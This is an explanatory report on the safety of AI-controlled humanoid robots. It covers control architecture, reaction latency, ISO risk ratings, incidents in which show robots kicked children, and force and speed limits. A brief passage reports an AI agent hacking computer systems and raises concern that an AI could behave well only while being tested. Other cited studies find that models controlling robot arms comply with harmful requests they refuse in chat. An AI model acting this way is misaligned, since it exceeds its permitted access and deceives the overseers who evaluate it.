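# Engineering design, gradual deployment and stress testing as safeguards against the risks of capable robots

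## What capable robots can do wrong and how three measures are meant to help

A capable robot can move among people, handle varied objects and carry out tasks for which nobody individually programmed it. Most industrial robots instead repeat a programmed motion inside a workcell, an area enclosed by barriers that keep people away from the moving machine. The barriers provide much of the protection, because they keep people out of reach even if the robot moves at the wrong moment. Makers of capable robots want to remove the barriers, since a robot that fetches and carries is of limited use in an enclosed space. Three other measures then provide most of the protection: engineering design that limits the harm a robot can do, stress testing to find failures before release, and deployment that widens in stages.

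The question of robot safety became more pressing in July 2026, when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2, an AI model that can control an entire humanoid body. Earlier versions mostly controlled the upper body for tabletop tasks. The new model can make a humanoid walk, crouch and stretch while it handles objects, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). After a single spoken request, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and placed it in a bin on the lowest one. The model can also control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement). Its success rates were 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb, 44 per cent for tying a trash bag and 40 per cent for sealing a ziplock bag, according to The Next Web's *Google's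 new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The robots are also slow. A smaller version of the model runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection, and adapts to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Legged robots are already in commercial use. At a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, Agility's Digit humanoids have moved more than 100,000 plastic totes, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont* (2026) lists the car maker Toyota's Canadian arm and the parts maker Schaeffler among Agility's other customers. Few humanoids are in use so far. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor's analysis, puts three robots at Agility's flagship customer and cites an industry founder's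 estimate that the number working worldwide is in the low thousands. That leaves time to get the safeguards right, but perhaps not much, because GXO and Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years.

### From an instruction to the motors

Suppose someone tells a humanoid to carry boxes from a rack to a packing bench. Many humanoids split such a job between two AI models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. An embodied reasoning model monitors the scene and plans the steps: walk to the rack, grip the top box, walk to the bench, set the box down. For each step, it calls a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. When a step ends, the reasoning model checks the result and moves on, tries again or requests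 help.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in Google's system, follows a continuous video feed and gives useful but rough estimates of how far a task has progressed. In a test reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from barely begun to nearly done, and picked the right band 57.4 per cent of the time.

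The VLA does not drive every motor itself. *CLIFT* (2026) trains one of Google's smaller VLAs for particular jobs on the Unitree G1 humanoid. There, the VLA takes in two head-camera images and the joint positions, and outputs target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a heading. A separate controller, which learned whole-body movement by trial and error, converts these into commands for all the joints and keeps the robot upright. In this set-up the VLA computes 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after the robot has carried out the old one.

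Other builders arrange the layers differently. Some leave out the VLA and let a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra send movement targets straight to the body's controller. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey and research agenda from the group Grid Robotics, describes these variants and adds a fast monitor that runs beside the whole chain. The monitor watches for events that need an immediate response, such as a person entering the workspace, and can slow or stop the body under fixed rules without waiting for the slower reasoning model.

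### Where a robot differs from a chatbot

A worker in an aisle keeps walking while a robot decides what to do, whereas a chatbot's user waits for the answer. If the worker approaches at 1.5 metres per second and the robot walks towards the worker at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres every second. The table shows how far the gap shrinks during each decision or update, using times from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* and *CLIFT*.

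| Part of the control chain | Time per decision or update | Gap closed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Body controller (balance, joints) | 1 to 20 milliseconds | 2.5 millimetres to 5 centimetres |
| VLAs and similar control skills | 5 to 200 milliseconds | about 1 to 50 centimetres |
| The G1's VLA, between plans | 1.6 seconds | 4 metres |
| GPT-6 Astra as planner, in a simulated city | 7.7 seconds | 19 metres |

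Google built ER 2 for speed, and Hansen and Xu describe its latency as below one second on one video task. Even a one-second delay uses up 2.5 metres here before the robot begins to brake. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that collisions in simulation rose about twelvefold when people and vehicles kept moving while the AI computed its next action, and most of those collisions happened during the computing itself. Real people and vehicles would presumably steer around a stationary robot more often than simulated ones do, so the twelvefold figure is a poor guide to real injury rates, but it is hard to dispute that the delay increases collisions. The safeguards that protect the worker at close range therefore have to be in the fast layers.

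Physical mistakes are also hard to undo. A coding agent that breaks a program can restore an earlier copy, but a robot cannot undo a broken wrist in the same way. Even ordinary software practices can become dangerous. A program that gets no reply to a command will often send it again, and if the robot had in fact obeyed, it will perform the movement twice. Cancelling a command carries a similar risk, because the software can accept the cancellation while the arm is still moving. Grid Robotics' researchers therefore want the system to track separately whether a stop has been requested, accepted and completed, and to send no conflicting command until it has confirmed that the stop is complete.

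A worn gearbox affects one robot, but a flaw in a new version of the VLA reaches every robot in the fleet that receives the update, possibly overnight, and all of them then fail in the same circumstances. Chatbot updates can spread flaws in the same way, but withdrawing a bad release stops most of the damage, while withdrawing a robot's software doesn't help the people the robot has already hurt.

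### Accident, misuse and unwanted goals

Harm can reach a person by three routes, and they call for different defences.

Robots can cause accidents without anyone intending harm, because a part fails, a walking robot falls, or the AI misjudges what is in front of it. Over hours of work, motors also heat up and the supply voltage sags under load, so the same command gradually produces a weaker or later movement. Misjudgement is a stranger problem for safety engineers because it can happen when every component works as designed. For example, a person might tell a robot holding a flammable aerosol to "put it down in front of you" when the robot is facing a hob it has only just switched off. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested AI models on scenes like this, where the instruction is innocent and the hazard (the possible source of harm) lies in the surroundings. The models acted unsafely in 14 per cent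 of cases when they only advised in chat and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm. Only models whose developers publish the weights showed this increase.

Misuse starts with a person who wants to cause harm, and hijacking with someone who takes over another person's robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found that six leading models refused 72 per cent of harmful requests in text, but only 18 per cent when they controlled a real robot's grippers. Several of the test instructions could be either misuse or an accident, depending on what the speaker knows. "Put the can on the burner" is an attack if the speaker knows that the can holds compressed air and an accident if the speaker doesn't, but the robot receives the same words in both cases.

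The remaining risk is that the AI controlling a robot might pursue goals that nobody gave it. The incidents that prompt this worry have so far been digital. Will Knight, reporting for WIRED on the release of Gemini Robotics 2, pointed to an unreleased OpenAI agent that had hacked several computer systems. An AI with similar tendencies could also do physical damage if it controlled a robot, though how likely that is remains a matter of judgement.

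The cause matters because safeguards are designed around assumptions about it. An engineer can estimate how often a brake will fail from how often similar brakes have failed before. Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for the one condition the engineer forgot. An AI with goals of its own might behave well for as long as it is being tested. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity. Some protections work against all three causes. A limit on walking speed makes a collision less severe whether a bug, a criminal or the AI caused it, provided that neither the criminal nor the AI can change the limit.

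### A humanoid carries boxes past a worker

Engineering design covers everything in the robot and its surroundings that limits harm regardless of what the AI commands. For example, suppose a humanoid weighs about 70 kilograms and carries a 10-kilogram box. At 1 metre per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 80 × 1², or 40 joules. At half that speed, it is 10 joules. The designer can also pad the arms, limit their force and fit a safety controller, which is a separate computer, built to a safety standard, that can stop the robot whatever its main software does. Each limit covers only certain failures. If the same robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules, about 16 times the energy of the walking robot, and a limit on walking speed does not reduce that amount. Cutting the power, the standard way to stop a malfunctioning robot arm, may cause such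 a fall.

An AI model that stops a robot when people come near can prevent accidents, but the designer cannot count on it. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person approached and resumed work once the area was clear, and Parada calls such stopping a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A humanoid carrying a heavy box in a shared aisle seems to fit that description. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version of the same feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For Google's smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device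 Model Card* recommends a reasoning model above it and safety-critical controllers for the particular hardware below.

A stress test looks for conditions under which the robot behaves unsafely, whereas an ordinary trial checks whether it can do the job. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, says that checks before release must keep the two separate, since a robot can deliver every box and still brush past someone's head on the way. For the box-carrier, testers might send a padded dummy out from behind a rack, let the load slip mid-stride, cut the network or have a supervisor order the robot to keep going. Suppose they discover that a tall box hides the floor ahead from the head cameras. The VLA, the reasoning model and any monitor that uses those cameras would then all miss a crouching worker. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices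 of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop what a single slice would let through. That works only if the holes are in different places, and here they line up because the safeguards rely on the same cameras. The designer could fix this by adding a separate sensor, perhaps at hip height, wired to the safety controller.

Gradual deployment means releasing a robot in stages, each wider than the last and each conditional on evidence from the one before. The humanoid might start in a closed-off aisle, then share it with a few trained staff, and only later work among everyone on every shift. At some point a worker will do something no tester imagined, such as ducking under the carried box to save a few steps. With one robot in one aisle, the result is a near miss and a report. GXO and Apptronik's plan resembles a gradual deployment in outline because it depends on successful trials,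 according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan works as a safety measure to the extent that a trial can fail for safety reasons as well as for moving too few boxes per hour.

None of the three measures works well alone. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, three robots that each work 16 hours a day will have it about once in 208 days, while a thousand robots will have it between one and two times a day. A small first stage exposes few people, but it also reveals only frequent failures, so a company that expands after three quiet months may have learned very little about the rare ones. Stress tests have to find those by provoking them. If the tests also miss a failure, the worker depends on the speed limit, the padding and the safety controller, so these have to be in place before the first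 shared shift. An update to the VLA can change how the robot moves around people even though its body stays the same. When that happens, part of the evidence from earlier tests and stages no longer applies.

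## Listing the hazards and setting how reliable the safeguards must be

A safety controller can fail, and how reliable it must be depends on the harm the robot could do to people without it. Engineers determine this through a risk assessment, usually following ISO 12100, the general machinery-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The designer defines how people will use the machine, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each one and reduces the risks that are too high. The designer then goes through the list again, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, cutting the power can make a walking robot fall.

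### Rating the box-carrying humanoid

Suppose the intended use of the humanoid from the warehouse example is to carry boxes of up to 10 kilograms, at up to 1 metre per second, in an aisle it shares with trained staff for 16 hours a day. The designer also has to cover foreseeable misuse, meaning anything people will predictably do against the instructions. For example, someone will eventually give the robot a 15-kilogram box because the trolley is broken. Attacks on the robot's software need a separate security analysis because they don't count as foreseeable misuse.

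A consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, offers a starting list of hazards for personal care robots, including battery charging, water and dust, falls and collisions, navigational errors, and incorrect autonomous decisions. Nobody knows how often a VLA will make a wrong decision in an unfamiliar aisle, so the designer does better to assume that it will and work out what would then limit the harm.

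Where protection depends on the control system, a second standard, ISO 13849-1, sets the required performance level (PL), a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest) for how reliably a safety function works. A safety function is an action of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes near. The assessor judges whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people come within reach often or for long, and whether someone in danger would be unlikely to get out of the way. If all three answers are no, the required level is PL a. A yes to the first question raises it by two steps and a yes to each of the others raises it by one, so three yeses require PL e.

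One safety function, for example, stops the humanoid when a worker is in its path. A robot and box weighing 80 kilograms could permanently injure someone by crushing them against a steel rack. Staff walk past all day, but they can see the robot coming and step aside, so the function needs PL d. If a worker is crouching with their back to the robot and can't avoid it, the function needs PL e. If the warehouse let people into the aisle for only a few minutes each shift, these requirements would fall to PL c and PL d respectively.

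These judgements are crude. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a worker would step aside in time, and in this example the answer changes the permitted failure rate tenfold.

ISO 12100 also sets the order in which designers must address a hazard. They first remove as much of the hazard as possible, for instance with a lighter box, a slower walking speed or a route that doesn't cross the staff's. They then guard against what remains, with a fence or a sensor that triggers a stop. Warnings, floor markings and training come last because they work only if people notice and obey them. Progress on the first step often makes the second easier. If the robot moves at half the speed, for example, a worker has twice as long to step aside.

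### What a performance level permits

Each grade stands for a range of PFHD, the probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously, meaning it would not act when needed. The last column shows that range multiplied by 5 million hours, the yearly total for 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFHD) | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
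|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 50 to 500 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 15 to 50 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 5 to 15 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0.5 to 5 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.05 to 0.5 |

A fleet whose stopping function only just meets PL d would therefore have about five dangerous failures of that function a year, and a robot usually has several safety functions. The rate in the earlier fleet example, one failure in 10,000 hours, is at the very bottom of PL a.

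A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person needs the safety function while it is out of action. Suppose the fleet has 2.5 dangerous failures a year and each robot tests its stopping function at the start of a 16-hour day. A failure then goes unnoticed for eight hours on average. If someone steps into a robot's path once in 200 hours of operation, a person will need the stop during about 4 per cent of the failures, which is one case in ten years across the whole fleet. If someone steps into the path every hour, the share rises to about 94 per cent and the fleet has more than two such cases a year. Testing the function every hour would cut that share to about 37 per cent. Some of these people will jump clear, and the padding and speed limit will keep others from being hurt.

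PFHD, however, covers only hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For software, ISO 13849-1 prescribes careful development practices instead of a failure rate. Even a high performance level doesn't guarantee that the designer chose the right function. A stopping function whose sensor covers nothing below waist height could reach PL e and still let the robot walk into a crouching worker every time.

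### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue in Urumqi, China, hit a boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which lists the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree. The venue had no rigid barrier and many children stood close to the robot, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a magazine report on accidents at robot shows.

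It is not known whether any part of the robot failed. A subheading in Vice's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes to unnamed engineers the view that the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article doesn't mention this again, and the AI Incident Database's editors describe the exact cause as not established. The risk assessment is much the same either way. A spinning kick is a hazard to anyone within reach even when the robot works perfectly, so the hazard lay in how the robot was used.

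Futurism reports that the G1 weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and has a joint torque of over 100 newton metres. At the end of a leg 0.6 metres long, that torque gives a force of about 170 newtons, not counting the momentum of the swing. The boy could have been hurt more seriously. In November 2025 a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth and needed three stitches. An assessor rating severity should therefore treat permanent injury as possible. The audience also stands close for the whole show, and a small child cannot see a spinning kick coming. Together, these factors give PL e.

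To reach PL e through the control system alone, the robot would have to detect a child within reach and stop a kick already under way, and the whole chain of sensors, computer and joints would have to average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Leaving the kick out of the routine, or putting up a rigid fence that the robot can neither reach across nor topple, would be far cheaper.

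Incidents at other shows support the order in ISO 12100, which puts warnings last. At a shopping centre in Linyi in March 2026, staff had put up warning tape and repeatedly told people to keep back, but a boy crossed the tape and was hit by the leg of a robot performing a martial-arts sequence, according to *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai. A fence did better at a shopping centre in Beijing, where a robot dog leapt forward after a customer pressed the wrong button. The children beside the fence were frightened, but nobody was hurt. The newspaper report *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (母, 2026) describes that incident and also surveys such venues, finding fixed fences at some, only tape at others and nothing at a few. One near miss is weak evidence that fences work, and a humanoid can topple onto people in a way that a robot dog cannot.

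The engineer Zhou Di told Yicai that operators could already limit joint torque and range of movement, but many shows leave those limits off for the sake of spectacle. Zhou wants these limits to be compulsory, along with rigid barriers for kicks and arm swings, a stop button within easy reach and trained operators.

### Finding hazards when every part works

An analysis of how each part could fail would probably miss the kick. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead from the losses to prevent. It treats safety as a problem of control, so analysts examine who or what can command the machine, and with what information.

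At the robot show, the loss is an injured spectator and the hazard is a person within reach of a moving limb. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The venue's manager sets rules for the operator, the operator starts routines, and the robot's controller moves the joints. The diagram also shows information flowing back, since the operator watches the crowd and should report to the manager but may fail to.

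The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe: it may come when it is dangerous, fail to come when it is needed, come at the wrong moment, or end too soon or last too long. When a child is within reach, for example, it is unsafe to start the kick, to send no stop command, or to send one only after the leg is already swinging.

The last step is to look for possible causes, and past accidents provide several. In Xiangyang, staff misjudged the safe distance while rehearsing an act not yet open to the public, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). In Linyi, the rental company said the robot could not break off a routine in time once it had received the command. In Shaanxi, a dancing robot failed to detect a child, hit the child in the face with its arm and kept dancing, according to the summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance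 in Shaanxi* (2026).

Each reason leads to a requirement that a particular party must meet. The robot's maker must let the operator stop a routine at any point. The venue must give the operator a clear view of everything within the robot's reach. Whoever programs a kick must work out how far away the audience has to stand, but when several companies are involved, it is easy for none of them to do this. After an earlier G1 kicked its trainer, Unitree said that the buyer had developed the combat routine and that Unitree had supplied only the hardware, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*. An assessment of the robot as Unitree shipped it would therefore not have covered the routine.

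Since August 2026 a development zone in Beijing has in effect added a regulator to this diagram. It issues trial permits for robot shows, and the first three companies registered seven robots and 14 safety officers, according to 新京报's *首个具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地* (2026). Permit holders must report every show to the regulator in advance and share live data on the robots' state, according to 人民日报海外版's *具身机器人演出有了“入场凭证”* (2026). The scheme also includes electronic fences that keep a robot inside its performance area, but someone still has to keep children out of that area.

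STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot replace performance levels. It helps establish which functions the robot and the people around it need, and the risk rating then sets how reliable each must be. The result also depends on what the analyst assumes when drawing the diagram. Some Beijing venues let children operate the robots for a fee, and an analyst who assumed a trained operator would miss the unsafe commands a child might send.

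### Which rules cover which robot

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The main rules for capable robots stood as follows in the second half of 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Current edition dates from 2025 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current in mid-2026, with a replacement for service robots in final approval |
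| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| China's first six national humanoid standards | Perception, planning, movement, handling and simulation tests | Published; voluntary; apply from 1 April 2027 |
| China's proposed mandatory standards | Include the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoids | Proposed on 2 December 2026 |
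| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, including robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

ISO (2025) published the new ISO 10218-1 in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work. The revision made the guidelines more precise and incorporated requirements for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Requirements for speed, force and stopping should stay useful longer than rules about particular AI methods, which could be obsolete before a standard that takes eight years is published.

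Existing standards fit balancing robots poorly. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, slides for the standards body ASTM, Prather notes that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. ISO 25785-1 should help in factories and warehouses, but it would not have covered the robot in Urumqi. According to ISO's summary, the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, as they may be at some shows. ISO 13482 is not an obvious fit either. The current edition is for personal care robots and excludes toys and industrial robots (ISO, 2014), and a kick-boxing clown does not clearly provide personal care. ISO says the final draft of its replacement also covers service robots in commercial use, so it might cover a performer.

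China has moved fastest on standards for humanoids. Its first six include a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a newspaper interview with one of the drafters. That would halve the box-carrier's top speed and cut its kinetic energy to a quarter. The limit is only a recommendation, and the standards themselves are voluntary, as RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) notes, so the newspaper overstates it by calling it a safety red line. Many of the other published figures concern performance, such as a 90 per cent success rate for gripping rigid objects with one arm, and a robot could meet those and still be dangerous.

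The mandatory standards would have more force, but they are at a very early stage. 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice from China's industry ministry, invites comments until 9 December on whether to start work on nine of them. 周 and 张 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the one on ethical design would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The code would not prevent an accident, but it could help investigators trace the robot afterwards.

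The EU's Machinery Regulation is already law and replaces the Machinery Directive. Before selling a robot in the EU, a maker must show that it meets the regulation's safety requirements, and compliance with an EU-recognised standard counts as evidence. If a machine-learning system with "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. This gives makers a reason to leave emergency stops to a conventional safety controller. It is unclear whether a VLA that a maker trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine also takes on the manufacturer's duties, and a software change can count as a substantial modification. A company that bought a humanoid and taught it to kick might therefore be legally responsible for that behaviour.

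The revision of ISO 13482 matters most for robots in homes. It covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but it has drawn sharp criticism. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise between a robot and a person. The robot's actions change what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. At the shows in Beijing, for example, children ran after a humanoid as an operator led it back to a café. A test with a stationary dummy would not show what happens if the robot then stops or turns round.

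ISO does provide test methods for the standard in a separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1. But according to ISO's description, each manufacturer chooses the tests and settings based on its own risk assessment, so two manufacturers could both claim to follow the standard after running different tests. Lee's complaint about enforcement is weaker, because enforcement is a job for laws such as the Machinery Regulation. There is also a case for delaying numerical limits, since so few humanoids have worked in homes that a committee might choose the wrong limits. Lee would presumably object that assumptions about safety become harder to change once the robots are on sale.

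Lee also objects that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, have no systematic part in writing the standard. Their involvement could change the engineering. A 30-year-old warehouse worker can usually step out of the way of a robot moving at 1 metre per second, but an 85-year-old with a walking frame often cannot, and for that person the same stopping function needs PL e instead of PL d.

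## Limiting injury with barriers and force limits

To limit injuries from moving robots, engineers have long either kept people out of the robot's reach or made the robot so light, soft and weak that a collision does little harm. ISO 12100 ranks both methods above warnings. People can work beside a force-limited robot, but it is considerably slower and carries considerably less than a fenced robot, which can be as fast and strong as the job requires.

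### Fences and interlocked doors

A fence works only if people cannot reach over or around it, so ISO 13857 sets rules for its size and position, as *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains. ISO 13855 covers laser scanners and light curtains, which detect people instead of blocking them.

The fence needs a door because someone will eventually have to go in to clear a jam or clean a sensor. An interlock is a switch that stops the robot when the door opens. Like any other safety function, it needs a performance level.

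After a robot has been stopped, a colleague might close the door and restart it without seeing the person inside. Lockout prevents this. Before entering, a worker switches off the energy supply, padlocks the switch and keeps the key. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* reports that an employee was injured at a car-parts factory where opening a gate turned off the robots and turntables but did not lock out their energy.

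The CDC, the US public health agency, recommends backing up the interlock with a device such as a light curtain or floor sensor that stops the robot when a worker crosses the barrier. It also recommends putting diagnostic instruments outside the fence, so that people have less reason to go in, and blocking off places where the robot could trap someone against a post. *Robotics*, a page from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites a case published in 1984 in which a worker entered the robot's range to do maintenance and was pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole.

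For the box-carrying humanoid, a fence would mean closing the aisle to staff and passing boxes through a hatch. This is reasonable for a fixed route, although a conveyor might then do the job more cheaply than a robot with legs. The fence would also have to withstand a falling 80-kilogram robot and box. Because the humanoid could break down anywhere along the aisle, the rescuer would need a way to isolate its battery before getting close.

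### How fast a robot may touch a person

When no fence separates a robot from people, the designer has to decide how hard the robot may hit someone. The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged. Much of the data behind them comes from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find how much pressure caused pain. Pain normally starts before injury does, so the limits include a margin against injury.

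The specification permits a sustained force of 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. It models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, attached to a 40-kilogram body mass, according to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The force limit doubles to 280 newtons for contact lasting less than half a second, because tissue tolerates a brief impact better than sustained pressure.

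Turning a force into a speed takes a few steps. Treat the robot and the body part as two masses, with the tissue as a spring between them. When they collide, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed. The kinetic energy lost on the way there has gone into the spring, and it equals ½mv², where v is the speed at which the two approached each other and m is their combined effective mass:

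m = (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

½mv² = F²/2k, so v = F ÷ √(km)

For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the combined mass is 15 × 40 ÷ 55, or 10.9 kilograms. With a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit is 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 10.9), or 0.54 metres per second. At that speed the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres and absorbs 1.6 joules. For a robot with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, the limit drops to 0.40 metres per second.

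A person with their back against a steel rack cannot move backward when the robot hits them. Zanella and colleagues argue that the designer should then treat the body mass as infinite, so that m equals the robot's mass, and use the sustained limit of 140 newtons. The table gives both results for the chest.

| Effective mass of the robot | Speed limit if the person can move back | Speed limit if the person is trapped |
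|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 40 kg | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| 80 kg | 0.34 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The specification lowers the force limit for trapped people but keeps the 40-kilogram body mass. This lets an 80-kilogram robot move at 0.17 metres per second, about 70 per cent faster than the limit in the table. If the person cannot move, their chest would have to absorb three times the energy that the 140-newton limit allows. The table's stricter calculation seems clearly right here, because a warehouse aisle has many things a person could be trapped against.

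Effective mass is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. ISO/TS 15066 lets the designer use the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. That suits an arm bolted to the floor, because the parts near the base barely move. A walking humanoid's whole body moves, so 80 kilograms is a better figure for a collision with its torso or the box it is carrying, though the effective mass of a swinging hand would be much lower. Even for fixed arms, the estimate can be too high or too low, because an arm's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of the blow.

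### What the limits cost in speed and payload

The box-carrying humanoid walks at 1 metre per second, about three times the limit of 0.34 metres per second for a person who can step back. At that limit, it would take 59 seconds to walk down a 20-metre aisle instead of 20. Where someone might be trapped, the limit is lower and the same walk would take more than three minutes. Even at the 0.5 metres per second that China's new standards recommend near people, a collision would produce about 410 newtons on the chest in this model, well above the 280 allowed.

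Payload also lowers the permitted speed. A light arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms may move at 0.84 metres per second when empty, but only 0.54 when carrying a 10-kilogram load. Slowing the robot isn't always enough to stay within the limit, because v is the speed at which the robot and person approach each other. A worker who walks into a stationary 80-kilogram robot at 1.5 metres per second exceeds the limit.

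Much of the lost time comes from not knowing whom the robot might hit, or where on the body. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with nothing in its gripper. When they calculated the arm's effective mass for each posture and assumed that the person could move back, the average limit was about 1.5 metres per second for the chest and 0.22 for the face. If the controller has no way to determine which body part is in the way, or whether the person could be trapped, it has to keep the arm to 0.10 metres per second throughout. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most force-limiting methods also slow the robot when nobody is nearby. A robot that slows only when someone approaches avoids this delay, but safety then depends on sensing the person and keeping enough distance.

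Soft covers can recover some of the lost speed. Padding acts as a second spring in series with the chest, so padding as stiff as the chest halves the overall stiffness and raises the speed limit by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. To let the 80-kilogram humanoid walk at 1 metre per second, the padding would have to compress by about 8.4 centimetres before the force reached 280 newtons. Foam cannot compress to zero thickness, so the layer would have to be even thicker, making the robot bulky for a narrow aisle. Padding on the robot's chest also doesn't protect a worker if the box the robot is carrying hits them first.

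Compliant joints reduce the effective mass of a robot arm. Someone who pushes on a geared arm also has to turn its motors, and a gear ratio of 100 makes a motor's inertia feel 10,000 times as large at the joint. A spring between the gearbox and the arm lets the arm give way before the motor has to move. But the spring also makes the arm harder to position precisely.

The formula covers only the energy of the moving robot, but a motor can keep pushing after the impact. The G1's leg can push with about 170 newtons, more than the 140 newtons permitted for sustained pressure on an adult chest. Capping the joint torque at 84 newton metres would reduce the force to that limit. The cap must hold even when the AI commands more torque, so it should be enforced by the motor drives or the safety controller.

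Early force-limited robots inferred contact from changes in motor current and then stopped. This helps with a sustained squeeze but comes too late for the initial impact. In the chest example, the force from an 80-kilogram robot peaks about 50 milliseconds after contact. Stopping the robot from 1 metre per second in that time would take about 1,600 newtons, twice its own weight. Its feet would slip long before they could supply that much force, so the robot has to be moving slowly before it touches anyone.

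### Sharp tools, heads and children

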